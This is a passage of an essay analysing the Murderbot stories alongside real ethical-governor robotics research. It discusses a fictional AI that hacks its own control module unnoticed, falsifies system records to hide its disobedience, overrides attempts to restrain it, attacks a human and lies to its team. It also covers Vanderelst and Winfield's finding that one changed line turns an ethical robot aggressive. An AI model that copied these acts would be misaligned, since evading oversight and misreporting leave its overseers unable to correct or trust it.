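The hack suggests the same design. Murderbot can still think, remember and shoot after disabling its module, so the module can't have been the foundation of its mind. Technicians can also replace a module, as they do in the season finale. The main evidence against this reading is Murderbot's remark about squashed impulses, which might mean that the module affects desires. It could equally mean that the module stops a SecUnit from acting on them, and the ComfortUnit's undiminished wish to kill makes that more likely.

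### A prisoner who can study the lock

A module that blocks only actions leaves the construct free to resent it and want it gone. Slocombe and Dennis observe that a constraint isn't very effective if its subject can choose to remove it, and that this weakness is odd in a society so frightened of rogue SecUnits. They offer two possible reasons why Murderbot's module didn't stop the hack. It may have detected no intent to harm, since Murderbot was trying to prevent more deaths, or it may not have detected that the hack would disable it.

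It seems more likely that the module failed to recognize the hacking, because most of the work was thinking. Murderbot used the specifications to work out the codes, so the module had little to block until Murderbot entered them and disabled it. The series implies much the same, since its Murderbot spends six months on the problem and the module, which punishes disobedience, apparently never detects the work.

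In *Artificial Condition*, ART asks why, if a SecUnit could hack its own module, the company didn't check the module periodically and find the hack. A plausible answer is that the company skipped the checks to save money, as it habitually does. That habit would also explain how the specifications ended up in a download to a SecUnit.

A construct can also get free by asking another that is already free to disable its module. The ComfortUnit asks Murderbot, which eventually does so. Slocombe and Dennis wonder why more units don't try to get free. The module may usually prevent it, they say, but then it is hard to see how Murderbot got as far as it did.

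### Governors for real robots

Engineers have built real devices on roughly this plan. In robotics, an ethical governor is a separate component that checks a machine's proposed actions and can veto them. Slocombe and Dennis explain that keeping it separate is attractive because the rest of the system may be too complicated for anyone to analyze, while a governor with a few simple rules can be predictable, and engineers can check that it does what they intended. In Wells's world, the human tissue makes the rest of the system unpredictable.

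Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech did some of the earliest work on governors, designing one for weapons that choose their own targets. The targeting system proposes a target, and the governor blocks the attack if it would break the laws of war or the rules for that conflict. If the governor allows the attack, it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that destroys the target with as little other damage as possible. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral and its controller proposed an attack. The governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural landmark. In another simulation, the governor allowed an attack on a convoy from a position that spared a hospital and an apartment building, although the people in a nearby taxi might still have died.

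The governor let the controller propose an attack on a funeral but blocked the attack itself, much as a SecUnit's module lets it think about murder but not commit it. Unlike the module, the governor inflicts no pain, and it doesn't need to because it can block a proposed attack before the weapon fires. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback, so he couldn't say whether the US Defense Department would use it.

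Winfield's group in Bristol put a governor into a physical robot. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given real robots even limited moral principles, and this was one of them. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, start from a robot and a person who are both near a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions. Before choosing, it simulates each one and scores the danger to itself and to the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

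| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Then, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and accepts a minor collision, although standing still would have kept it perfectly safe.

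To test this, they used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimeters with a virtual hole 60 centimeters square. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the governor. Robot H stood in for the human and could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole. Twice a second, a simulator on a laptop tested about 30 possible next actions for A and predicted what would happen to both robots over the following ten seconds.

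On its own, A steered around the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route, moved into H's path so that H swerved to avoid a collision, and then went on to its own goal. This worked in every run. In the final test, a second stand-in human headed for the hole at the same time as H. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them about 58 percent of the time and both 9 percent of the time. In the remaining runs, it sometimes went back and forth between the two until it was too late to rescue either.

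Even the 58 percent depended heavily on luck. Small differences in when and where the robots started meant that A sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier and dealt with it. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but decided against it because they thought the choice should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. They didn't claim the robot was ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept. The experiment was also very simple. A's model of the arena was programmed in advance, and an overhead tracking system supplied the position of everything in it. The experiment does show that a machine can act in real time on a rule about someone else's safety, even when doing so reduces its own.

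### Changing one line

Winfield later gave reasons to doubt the whole approach. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) set up a version of the shell game with two humanoid robots about 60 centimeters tall. One played a human choosing between two buttons without knowing which was correct, and the other played an assistant that had the correct answer. About once a second, the assistant evaluated five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up.

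It then scored each outcome. For the human and for itself, it took the predicted final distance *d* from the wrong button, in meters, and calculated

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The result is close to 0 for someone standing at the wrong button and close to 1 for someone well away from it. What the assistant did with the two scores depended on a single line of code:

- The **ethical** robot used only the human's score. When the human headed for the wrong button, it waved its arms and pointed to the right one.
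- The **competitive** robot used only its own score. It went to the right button itself and ignored the human, sometimes blocking the way.
- The **aggressive** robot used the human's score with a minus sign in front. It pointed to the wrong button when the human was about to choose correctly, and gained nothing by it.

Vanderelst and Winfield called this result hardly surprising. A robot has to predict what will be good for someone in order to help them, and it can use the same prediction to harm them. They worried about dishonest manufacturers and about owners who change the settings, but most about hackers. They argued that a robot without explicit ethics is also vulnerable, but takes more work to turn into a weapon. A robot whose good behavior depends on a few rules gives an attacker a small and obvious target. Encryption might help, though not against someone who steals the keys. They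 had serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into machines like driverless cars. Slocombe and Dennis describe the problem as a "single point of failure".

This was a toy experiment, and a more complicated set of values might not flip so neatly, but the warning still fits Wells's story. Everyone who rents a SecUnit relies on one component, so whoever can alter that component controls a heavily armed guard. Murderbot frees itself by hacking its governor module, and GrayCris tries to exploit the same reliance on hardware with a combat override module.

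### The miner in the shaft

"Compulsory", a story *Wired* published online in December 2018, compares an obedience module with an ethical governor, although neither is working in it. Murderbot has already hacked its module and is guarding a mine when one miner bumps another, Sekai, off a platform and into a shaft. According to Murderbot Wiki's *Compulsory*, Murderbot is on duty to prevent things like theft and violence among the workers. Rescuing people isn't its job. HubSystem orders it to stay in position because a safety bot is on its way. But the mine's owners are cheap, and the nearest safety bot is 200 meters up. Murderbot expects Sekai to be a "smoldering lump" by the time the bot arrives.

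A working governor module would punish or prevent a jump into the shaft because jumping would disobey the order to stay, regardless of what happened to Sekai.

Winfield's rule leads to the opposite result. Suppose that staying put has a danger score of 0 for Murderbot and 10 for Sekai, while jumping has a score of 6 for Murderbot and 2 for Sekai. These numbers are invented, but the exact values hardly matter. Because Sekai isn't equally safe in both cases, the rule uses its other branch, which picks the action least dangerous for Sekai, which is to jump. That branch ignores the danger to Murderbot. It also ignores the order, because no part of the rule deals with orders. The rule has rough counterparts to Asimov's laws about protecting humans and protecting oneself, but not to the one about obedience.

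A governor that only vetoed harmful actions would not help Sekai, because standing still harms nobody directly. Asimov's first law covers her case because it also forbids allowing harm through inaction, and it would take priority over HubSystem's orders because obedience ranks below it.

Winfield's rule relies on correct predictions. If the safety bot could reach Sekai in time, Sekai would be equally safe whether or not Murderbot went, and the rule would keep Murderbot where it was. HubSystem has in effect told Murderbot that help is coming. Unlike an obedience module, a governor using Winfield's rule would have to judge whether that was true. Accepting the report would let Sekai die, but wrongly rejecting such a report would send an armed SecUnit down a shaft for nothing.

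In the story, Murderbot jumps and saves Sekai. It alters HubSystem's records to show that the system ordered the rescue, because an unexplained act of disobedience would expose the hack. It says it isn't entirely sure why it does such things, and suggests that free will after so much control does "weird things to your impulse control". Slocombe and Dennis interpret the rescue as a choice, though Murderbot doesn't recognize it as one. Murderbot does on its own what an ethical governor would have made it do, and it can do so only because its actual governor is broken.

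### Enforcing orders and enforcing ethics

The company has good commercial reasons to build an obedience module. Checking whether a SecUnit is following its orders is much easier than checking whether someone will come to harm. An ethical governor has to make predictions, and somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how to weigh one harm against another. Slocombe and Dennis note that harm can include distress or a loss of privacy, and that some researchers have proposed using several governors for different values, which requires a way to resolve conflicts between them. A machine with a good ethical governor would also sometimes refuse its owner's orders, and the owners of that mine wouldn't pay extra for a SecUnit that left its post to save workers.

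A governor module makes a SecUnit only as safe as the people who control it, so anyone in the Corporation Rim who feels safe around a SecUnit because its module works is trusting its owner. GrayCris uses constructs to commit murder, which Slocombe and Dennis take as a sign that the module enforces whatever one party imposes on another rather than any universal ethics. The module that stops a SecUnit from killing its own clients would also stop it from refusing an order to kill someone else's clients.

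Removing the module is not necessarily safe. The module had kept Murderbot from showing that it cares about the people around it, but it had also kept the ComfortUnit from acting on its wish to kill Tlacey. When Murderbot frees the ComfortUnit, it tells the ComfortUnit not to hurt anyone on the station but has no way to enforce this.

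## Three sets of killings: under another's control, by malfunction and by choice

In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot travels to a mine where it believes it once killed many clients. It tells ART, the research ship's intelligence, that it can think of only two explanations. Either it killed them because of a malfunction and hacked its governor module afterward, or it hacked the module so that it could kill them. ART finds this illogical and wants to establish first whether the killings happened at all. If they did, ART wants to know whether Murderbot caused them or somebody used it to cause them, and in that case who benefited.

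Slocombe and Dennis quote this conversation to show how little Murderbot knows about its own part in the deaths. ART's questions are just as useful for the television series, where SecUnits kill people in different circumstances. GrayCris takes over another team's SecUnits and uses them to kill people. Murderbot has a fragment of memory of 57 dead clients but doesn't know what it did. It also shoots Leebeebee by choice.

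### DeltFall and the combat override module

In the third episode, Murderbot walks alone into the habitat of the DeltFall survey team. It finds the team dead and several SecUnits destroyed, but tells its own clients that everything is fine. It defeats one hostile SecUnit before a second catches it from behind. In the fourth episode, this attacker drags Murderbot into an operating room instead of destroying it. Murderbot can't understand why until it sees the combat override module and works out what must have happened to DeltFall's SecUnits.

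The module plugs into a port at the back of the neck. According to Quinn Que's recap *Murderbot – Escape Velocity Protocol*, Murderbot says in voiceover that it will be under complete enemy control in ten minutes, and that the module hides its effects so that a SecUnit doesn't notice the change and can't explain it later. The module takes control gradually. Murderbot knows it has something to tell Mensah but can't remember what. When it reaches for the module, something inside it stops its hand. Its sensors no longer register the enemy SecUnit as a threat. It also hallucinates that it is a crew member in *Sanctuary Moon* and that Mensah is the captain.

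In the novella, Wells calls the result a "gun puppet". Slocombe and Dennis point out that a SecUnit has a hierarchy of controls, in which an override module can overrule the governor module. This explains how DeltFall's SecUnits could kill their own clients, which a governor module normally prevents. It also explains why Murderbot is still vulnerable after its hack, which freed it from the company's orders but left the port in its neck where an override module can be inserted.

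GrayCris is clearly responsible for the DeltFall deaths. The SecUnits that killed the DeltFall team had no control over their actions and, if the module worked on them as it does on Murderbot, no idea that anything was wrong. Leebeebee later tells the team that somebody hijacked DeltFall's SecUnits and turned them on their clients. She lies about a great deal, but this part of her story is probably true, because she works for the attackers and it matches what Murderbot has just been through.

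The company may also share some of the blame. In the eighth episode, the team concludes that someone there probably took a bribe to keep GrayCris off the map. They doubt the company knew that GrayCris would kill anyone, since clients' deaths would hurt its business. If they are right, the employee helped GrayCris stay hidden but did not choose the murders that followed.

GrayCris wants the Preservation team to die the same way. The enemy SecUnit keeps missing easy shots at them, and Murderbot realizes that GrayCris intends for it to kill them. The series doesn't dwell on the advantage of this method, but it would let GrayCris use the fear of rogue SecUnits to hide its own role. Anyone who investigated would find clients killed by their own SecUnit, which is what people in the Corporation Rim expect from a rogue.

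The enemy SecUnits may have had little choice either, since constructs are property and their owners can enforce orders. Nobody on the team considers this. Mensah vomits after killing one with a piece of mining equipment, but when the hopper's landing gear crushes another, Pin-Lee and Arada cheer. They had good reason to stop it, since it had been shooting at their friends, but two episodes later the death of a human attacker horrifies them.

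### Why Murderbot shoots itself

Unlike DeltFall's SecUnits, Murderbot has some warning. With less than a minute left, it pulls the module out of its neck and breaks it, but the program is already in its head. Targeting marks appear over its clients' faces. It tells them they need to kill it, and they refuse. It takes Mensah's weapon, says it is sorry and shoots itself in the chest.

If Murderbot had done nothing in that minute and then killed Mensah, GrayCris would still have been mainly to blame. But Murderbot would have shared some of the blame, because it knew what was about to happen and could still move its arm. A driver who feels a seizure coming and stays on the highway is partly to blame in much the same way.

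Doux Reviews' *Murderbot Escape Velocity Protocol* (2025) asks whether Murderbot fired to save the scientists or because it couldn't bear to lose control. There is evidence for both. While the module is taking hold, Murderbot worries that its "useless clients" are now completely defenseless. But it also dreads losing control more than anything else, at least in the novella, where it hacked its governor module to prevent a repeat of an earlier loss of control. The episode doesn't separate these motives, and perhaps nobody could, since Murderbot dreads losing control largely because of what it might do to people.

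The scientists insist that there must be another way, and in a sense they are right. Back at their habitat, Bharadwaj and Arada remove what is left of the module, and Murderbot recovers. So it didn't have to die, as long as it was unable to shoot for a while. But nobody knew this yet, and the team could hardly have operated on an armed SecUnit that was about to turn on them.

The shooting is also the best evidence in the first half of the season of what Murderbot does when it must choose between its clients' lives and its own. Reactor's *Murderbot Makes Some Awkward Choices in “Rogue War Tracker Infinite”* (2025) notes that Murderbot has considered abandoning or killing everyone several times, yet it tried to kill itself to save them, which surprises even Leebeebee.

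### The 57 clients

The series hints at an older killing from the start. TV Insider's *‘Murderbot’ Creator on Robot’s Trash Talk & That Interrogation Scene* mentions flashbacks to a very violent event in the first two episodes. In one early episode, Murderbot calms Arada by using lines from one of its shows to promise her that everything will be okay. Brett notes that at the end of that episode, it repeats the lines to itself while reliving horrific memories.

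Part of the truth comes out in the eighth episode. Gurathin needs surgery but refuses painkillers because he has been an addict, so Murderbot connects itself to his data port to switch off his pain. The connection works in both directions, and Gurathin uses it to search Murderbot's memory. He finds a fragment that seems to show Murderbot was involved in the deaths of 57 miners on an earlier job. He tells the others that Murderbot is a defective unit "just one thought away from killing everyone".

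Murderbot denies that it killed clients wantonly or knowingly. According to Que's *Murderbot – Foreign Object*, Murderbot suggests that somebody could have fitted it with a combat override module or that a client could have given the order, but it can't be sure of either. When Gurathin again calls it defective, it answers, "Maybe."

Gurathin has good reason to be alarmed, but the fragment shows only that Murderbot was involved, not why. The override explanation isn't far-fetched, because the team has recently seen such a module at work. But an override module stops its victim from knowing that anything has changed, so Murderbot would probably have no memory of one whether or not it had been there.

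The books are more definite. In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot finds out how it came to lose control and kill its clients at a mine called Ganaka Pit. Another mining installation wanted to get its shipment to the cargo transport first, so somebody created malware and sent it to Ganaka Pit inside an update for the ComfortUnits. The malware was supposed to spread from them to the hauler bots and shut those down long enough to delay Ganaka Pit's shipment.

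Instead it spread through the ComfortUnits' data feeds to SecSystem, the mine's security system, and from there to the SecUnits, bots and drones. Infected SecUnits attacked each other, and bots smashed into anything that moved. The malware didn't affect the ComfortUnits, who noticed that the SecUnits weren't acting together. Four ComfortUnits decided to reset SecSystem by hand and walked into the fighting to try to save whoever was still alive.

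So, to answer ART's questions, the killings happened, an outside influence caused them, and a competitor stood to benefit. This resembles DeltFall, except that there GrayCris chose its victims and made SecUnits kill them. At Ganaka Pit nobody was controlling the SecUnits, and the saboteurs wanted a delay rather than a massacre. They were still seriously to blame, because they released a program they couldn't contain into a mine full of people and armed machines. Whoever ran the mine had also connected its systems in a way that let an update for ComfortUnits reach the guards' weapons.

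Slocombe and Dennis conclude that Murderbot killed people but isn't culpable, because the malware had taken away the mind it needed to decide anything. That seems right, but knowing the cause doesn't entirely settle the matter for Murderbot. After learning the truth, it still insists that it hacked its governor module. Slocombe and Dennis read this as a way of claiming some agency, since the hack, unlike the killings, was its own doing.

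However, the hack may not have made Murderbot much safer. The malware came through SecSystem, and the book's explanation doesn't show that disabling the governor module would have kept it out.

The killings also give the name Murderbot a different meaning in each version. In the books, according to Slocombe and Dennis, Murderbot calls itself that because of what it remembers doing. In the series, it picks the name on a whim right after the hack, and Brett connects the name with Murderbot's fantasies of killing the humans who annoy it. Viewers can take the name as a joke for seven episodes, until Gurathin discovers it and the 57 deaths at the same time.

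The first season doesn't confirm the explanation in *Artificial Condition*, including the malware, the rival mine and the ComfortUnits' rescue attempt. Viewers know that 57 people died and that Murderbot was involved, but not whether it killed any of them, what caused the deaths or whether anybody tampered with it. The scripts for the second season reportedly draw on *Artificial Condition*, so the series is likely to give an answer, but the Weitzes could change the book's explanation.

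### What Leebeebee is for

Leebeebee appears only in the series. As Pajiba's *Apple TV's Murderbot Takes a Big Departure from the Novels* points out, nobody at DeltFall survives in the books, so readers had reason to be suspicious when a survivor emerged from the bushes.

In Reactor's *Murderbot Showrunners Chris & Paul Weitz on How David Lynch Evoked Their Take on Sanctuary Moon* (2025), Chris Weitz said Leebeebee was the addition he had most loved making. He called her a really fun character, praised Anna Konkle's acting and said Wells liked the character as an extension of the world she had built. He was speaking before the premiere and avoiding spoilers, so he didn't say how Leebeebee dies.

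Britt argued in *Murderbot Just Changed the Books With A Brilliant Twist*, written after Leebeebee's first episode, that the character let a faithful adaptation surprise the book's readers, since she was the first major character without a counterpart in it. Reactor's reviewer thought the writers wanted her to show a stark contrast between Preservation and the Corporation Rim, above all in how people treat constructs. Leebeebee forces a kiss on Murderbot and twice fantasizes about making it have sex with her. The reviewer understood the point but didn't think the show had to put Murderbot through this to make it.

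She also shows what the Corporation Rim does to its human workers. She tells Bharadwaj that after years of hard work, she took her current contract only because it would free her from servitude sooner. When Bharadwaj suggests joining them on Preservation, she declines because she needs the money. Wilson (2025), in *‘Murderbot’ Episode 6 Recap*, thinks that living where people need a license to have children partly explains why someone like her would betray the team to get ahead. Some of what she says may be part of her cover, but Telltale TV's *Murderbot Season 1 Episode 6 Review* (2025) finds desperation in her behavior even after she drops the act.

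Leebeebee is therefore under pressure, but nobody is controlling her actions, and she could have accepted Bharadwaj's offer. Her situation makes what she does easier to understand, but she is responsible for it in a way that DeltFall's SecUnits aren't for what they did.

She probably matters most to the story because Murderbot kills her entirely by its own decision. In the A.V. Club's *Murderbot unloads its best, most cohesive episode yet*, the reviewer complains that the books get cozy so quickly that readers can't see Murderbot as anything but heroic, however often Wells reminds them of the guns in its arms, and finds the darker version in this episode far more interesting.

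### The shot

The killing is a little more complicated than some accounts make it sound, and the details affect how it should be judged. The A.V. Club, for example, says Murderbot "wastes exactly zero time", as though it walked in and fired.

By the time Murderbot and Mensah get back to the habitat, Leebeebee has demanded the team's data at gunpoint and shot Gurathin in the knee. Bharadwaj has tried and failed to reason with her. TV Obsessive's *Murderbot S1E6 Recap* (2025) reports that she has also admitted to working for the people who attacked DeltFall and to blowing up the emergency beacon to kill Murderbot and Mensah. When Murderbot comes in and tells her to put down the weapon, she pulls Gurathin in front of her, presses the gun to his temple and starts to say what she will do if Murderbot moves again. Murderbot shoots her in the head before she can finish the sentence.

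Most legal systems allow people to kill to defend someone else if the danger is immediate and nothing less would stop it. The danger here was immediate, and Leebeebee had already shown that she would shoot. Whether anything less would have stopped her is less clear. Murderbot gave her one order and perhaps a few seconds to obey it. It didn't try to keep her talking, although in the ninth episode it stalls GrayCris for some time with awkward small talk and lines from *Sanctuary Moon*. Leebeebee also wanted information from Gurathin, so she had some reason to keep him alive. But she had four other hostages, and wounding her or negotiating for longer might have ended with her pulling the trigger.

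The shot was probably justified, but Murderbot was casual about the risk to the man it was saving. Gurathin, covered in blood, shouts that Murderbot could have killed him. It replies that there was a chance, but that everything turned out fine. That is a poor defense, because a good result doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. Wilson wonders whether Murderbot's dislike of Gurathin made it more willing to risk his life. Nothing in the scene proves this, but the reply doesn't help rule it out.

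Killing her also deprives the team of information. She knew who had hired her, and the team doesn't find out until two episodes later, when security recordings show them a GrayCris logo and a GrayCris representative with a message for them. Telltale TV found it disappointing that she dies just as the episode begins to get into the deeper mystery.

At the end of the episode, Murderbot is alone, repairing itself. In voiceover, it says the team had begun to feel they knew it and to think it was becoming like them before it blew up Leebeebee's head. It says of the killing, "And that…felt good".

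The A.V. Club suggests that Murderbot might have enjoyed killing, protecting its clients, or reminding them to stop treating it as something it isn't. The last explanation fits the monologue best, since most of it is about the team's mistaken idea of Murderbot. Murderbot may also simply have been glad that Leebeebee was dead, because she had sexually harassed it and nobody on the team had stopped her.

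A killing can be justified even if the killer enjoys it. A guard who saves a hostage may well be glad about it, and Murderbot reports how it felt afterward, not why it fired. But its feelings matter for the future, because no governor module will hold it back next time. Murderbot is safer to be around if it was glad that Gurathin survived than if it found out that it likes killing people, and it doesn't say which is true. Just before this, a *Sanctuary Moon* scene describes feelings as commands that come from inside. Murderbot no longer has to follow anyone else's commands, so its behavior depends a good deal on its feelings.

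Murderbot chooses to kill Leebeebee in the sixth episode and the GrayCris team in the ninth. It lures the team to the launchpad of their own beacon, and the launch kills them. The scientists become uneasy once they understand the plan. According to the recap *Murderbot – All Systems Red*, Mensah calls it murder and pleads for a better way, and Murderbot says it can't think of one. More people die than in the sixth episode, but the scientists are partly responsible this time, because they have had a chance to object and Gurathin has to break into GrayCris's computers and launch the beacon for the plan to work. They had no such part in Leebeebee's death, because Murderbot killed her before anyone else in the room could speak.

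### What obedience and freedom prevent

DeltFall's SecUnits presumably had working governor modules when they killed their clients, as did Murderbot at Ganaka Pit in the books. A company engineer could reply that these were security failures, and that obedience keeps people safe as long as only the rightful owner can give orders. On this view, the company should remove the neck port and keep ComfortUnit updates away from armed guards.

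Those changes would probably have saved both groups of clients, but they wouldn't stop a rightful owner who wants people dead, as GrayCris does. Better security would make GrayCris's SecUnits more dangerous to everyone else, since nobody could interfere with their orders.

Freedom from the governor module doesn't prevent killing either. Murderbot's module is disabled both when it shoots itself to protect its clients and when it shoots Leebeebee. Without the module, it can act on its own judgment, which can be generous, hasty or both. The four ComfortUnits at Ganaka Pit complicate the comparison. Their modules were working, but they had no orders, and they used the limited freedom this gave them to try to save people. What a construct wants can therefore matter even while its module is working, as long as nobody is giving it orders.

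Freedom makes it easier to say who is responsible. DeltFall's SecUnits killed their clients for GrayCris's reasons, so it would be pointless to ask them why. Gurathin can ask Murderbot why it risked his life, and Murderbot has to give its own answer, even if it can only say that it might have killed him but didn't.

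## Gurathin's suspicion and Mensah's decision to trust

Gurathin suspects Murderbot from the first episode, long before it fires the shot that could have killed him, and he argues with Mensah about it for most of the season. They mostly agree about what Murderbot has done but disagree about what its behavior shows. Neither can hear Murderbot's voiceover, so they have to judge it by what it says and does.

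### A suspiciously kind SecUnit

Gurathin first becomes alarmed when Murderbot opens its helmet and comforts Arada after the animal attack. According to Fandom's *Eye Contact*, a fan-written episode guide, ordinary SecUnits aren't supposed to bond with their clients, and emotional support is a job for a different kind of machine. Gurathin is therefore right that this SecUnit is unusual, but that doesn't mean it is dangerous. A SecUnit that meant to harm the team would have little reason to draw attention to itself by soothing someone.

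Mensah knows about the same incident and is less worried. According to The Geekiary, she talks to Murderbot privately at the end of the first episode, and afterward it suspects that she has guessed something. It can't tell whether she would report it to the company or help it.

In the second episode, Gurathin tests Murderbot by making it look him in the eye, which it hates. Many viewers connect the scene with autism. The test could reveal that Murderbot is hiding feelings, but not which ones. A SecUnit that liked the team and was afraid of exposure might squirm just as much as one planning to kill them. Gurathin also asks about its missing memories, which turns out to be a much better question. Murderbot distracts him with a video feed of Arada, Pin-Lee and Ratthi.

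Gurathin's caution nearly gets Mensah killed on a trip without her bodyguard, and she tells him afterward she is unhappy with his advice. Trusting a hostile SecUnit could get the team killed, but the planet is dangerous enough that distrusting a friendly one could too.

### What the hack proves

In the fifth episode, the team takes Murderbot home after it shot itself to avoid killing them. In voiceover, Murderbot calls this very stupid. Gurathin connects to its systems to help restart it and discovers that it disabled its governor module before they rented it. It wakes up apparently unable to move, with the whole team looking at it.

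Gurathin accuses Murderbot of sabotage and of somehow working with DeltFall's SecUnits. Reactor's reviewer says everyone knows this is a stretch. When the discussion turns to whether the company is behind the sabotage, Murderbot explains why that is unlikely. According to Que, it says the company could simply have poisoned the team's air or water, but would then have had to pay out on their life insurance.

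Gurathin could make a better argument. Murderbot has pretended to be under control since they met it. It told them everything was fine at DeltFall. They learned about the hack only because he happened to be inside its systems, so they don't know what else it is hiding. Even its honest answers might be wrong, since an override module can keep a SecUnit from noticing that anything has changed.

Bharadwaj answers that Murderbot has been free all along and still went out of its way to protect them. TV Obsessive's *Murderbot S1E5 Recap* (2025) credits Mensah with part of this argument, which wins over most of the team. The argument depends on Gurathin's own discovery, which showed that Murderbot had a choice. While the team believed that the governor module was working, they could learn almost nothing about Murderbot's character from a rescue, because any SecUnit would have had to protect them.

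Gurathin says the amount of time Murderbot spends watching *Sanctuary Moon* disturbs him most. He doubts it could really be so interested. Ratthi tests this by deliberately getting a plot point wrong, and Murderbot corrects him at once. The others are impressed, although a machine with the episodes in its memory could presumably have looked up the answer.

Then Gurathin announces that he will keep Murderbot immobilized indefinitely. Murderbot calmly tells him this won't work and seizes him by the throat. It has hacked the habitat's central system too, so it can override the commands meant to hold it still. The others beg it to let go. It does, says "I'm done," and turns to leave.

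This scene could support either Gurathin's suspicion or Mensah's trust. Gurathin has just learned about a second hack from a SecUnit that attacks people who want to restrain it. Ready Steady Cut (2025) similarly argues that Murderbot may still be capable of murdering them under the right circumstances, even though it hasn't done so yet. But Murderbot could have acted at any time during the debate, and if it had behaved well only to avoid discovery, it no longer had a reason to. It might even have saved itself from the company's acid by killing everyone who knew about the hack, but it let Gurathin go.

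Mensah runs after Murderbot and offers a deal. The team will keep its secret and let it decide its own future if it keeps protecting all of them, including Gurathin. Murderbot suspects that she is just saying whatever will keep her in control, but it agrees. Its doubt is reasonable, since people promise all sorts of things to someone who could easily kill them. Mensah had given it better evidence of her goodwill an episode earlier, when she went into DeltFall's habitat to rescue it.

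Mensah's offer might also make the team safer. A SecUnit has a reason to silence them if it expects them to report it, and it loses that reason if it believes her.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A hostile SecUnit in hiding would have good reasons to rescue its clients, because letting them die might expose it and it might need them later. The team has already unknowingly taken in one infiltrator, Leebeebee.

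Soap Central's *Murderbot episode 7 recap* reports that Gurathin's former employers forced him to spy on Mensah and plant fake research to discredit her. She helped him recover from his addiction, and he abandoned the mission and confessed. The recap mistakes the Corporation Rim for a single corporation, so its details need some caution. Gurathin knows from experience that someone can be pleasant to Mensah while working against her, and she knows that such a person can change sides.

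The value of a rescue as evidence depends on how much more likely a friendly unit is to perform it than a hostile one. The numbers below are invented. Suppose Murderbot is either friendly, meaning it wants its clients to live, or hostile and hiding it. Someone who has no idea which is true starts at odds of 1 to 1.

If a friendly unit would carry out the rescue in the first episode 90 percent of the time, and a hostile one hiding its intentions would do so 60 percent of the time, the rescue multiplies the odds that Murderbot is friendly by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The odds go from even to 1.5 to 1. Although the rescue saved two people's lives, it raises the probability that Murderbot is friendly only from 50 to 60 percent.

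Then Murderbot shoots itself to protect the team. Suppose a friendly unit would do this half the time and a hostile one only 1 percent of the time. The shooting then multiplies the odds that Murderbot is friendly by 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, raising them to 75 to 1, a probability of almost 99 percent. A friendly unit is less likely to shoot itself than to carry out an ordinary rescue, but the shooting is far stronger evidence because a hostile unit has hardly any reason to do it. A hostile unit behaves well to get something later, and it can't get that if it is dead.

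The same reasoning weakens Gurathin's case. He treats Murderbot's secrecy about the hack as damning, but a friendly rogue unit would hide it too, since the company would destroy the unit whether it was friendly or hostile. If 95 percent of friendly units and 99 percent of hostile ones would keep the secret, Murderbot's secrecy hardly changes the odds that it is hostile.

### How independent are the two acts?

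Multiplying 1.5 by 50 assumes that the two acts are independent among hostile units and also among friendly ones. For example, hostile units that rescue clients must be just as likely to shoot themselves as hostile units that don't.

A series of similar rescues would probably fail this test. If ten rescues were independent and each multiplied the odds by 1.5, they would raise the odds to about 58 to 1. But suppose that 60 percent of hostile units decide on the first day to always act like perfect guards, and that 90 percent of friendly units also always act that way. All ten rescues would then follow from that one decision, so together they would raise the odds no more than the first rescue alone.

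The shooting is safer to count separately, because a unit could impersonate a guard very well without shooting itself in the chest. Still, 1 percent could be too low for a hostile unit, which might have fired only because it dreads being controlled, or because it expected the team to repair it. Murderbot says in voiceover, "Guess I'm not dead, despite my best efforts", which suggests that it expected to die, but the team doesn't hear this.

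If a hostile unit would shoot itself 10 percent of the time, the act multiplies the odds by only 5. The starting odds matter too, since someone who believes what people in the Corporation Rim say about rogues wouldn't start at 1 to 1:

| Odds at the start | Chance that a hostile unit shoots itself | Odds after both acts | Probability that Murderbot is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1% | 75 to 1 | 99% |
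| 1 to 1 | 10% | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 1 to 20 | 1% | 3.75 to 1 | 79% |
| 1 to 20 | 10% | 0.375 to 1 | 27% |

Mensah could plausibly be in the first row and Gurathin in the last, even though both had seen the same two acts and done the arithmetic correctly.

Mensah doesn't need to be nearly certain that Murderbot is friendly to decide to keep it. Somebody on the planet has just killed an entire survey team. Suppose that the scientists have a 20 percent chance of surviving without Murderbot, 70 percent if they keep it and it is friendly, and none if they keep it and it is hostile. Keeping it improves their chances if the probability that it is friendly exceeds 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29 percent. Even the most suspicious row of the table is only just below that threshold. Gurathin's plan to keep Murderbot immobilized would have been a sensible compromise, but Murderbot could override the immobilization.

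### The name, the deaths and the missing four years

In the novella, Gurathin reveals the hack, the name and the 57 deaths in the same confrontation, so Mensah knows about all three when she decides what to do about Murderbot. The series spreads these revelations over several episodes. Mensah makes her promise in the fifth without knowing about the name or the deaths, which come out in the eighth.

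Neither character behaves well in the later scene. Que reports that Murderbot links itself to Gurathin partly to get back at him for searching its mind. It goes through his memories and blurts out his feelings for Mensah. He retaliates by telling everyone what it calls itself. Murderbot replies, "That was private," a line that The A.V. Club's *Murderbot is never better than when it's The Skarsgård And Dastmalchian Show* traces to the books.

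Murderbot first claims that Gurathin is delirious. This lie is harder to excuse than the earlier ones, because the team already knew about the hack, had agreed to protect Murderbot, and had just spent three episodes trusting it.

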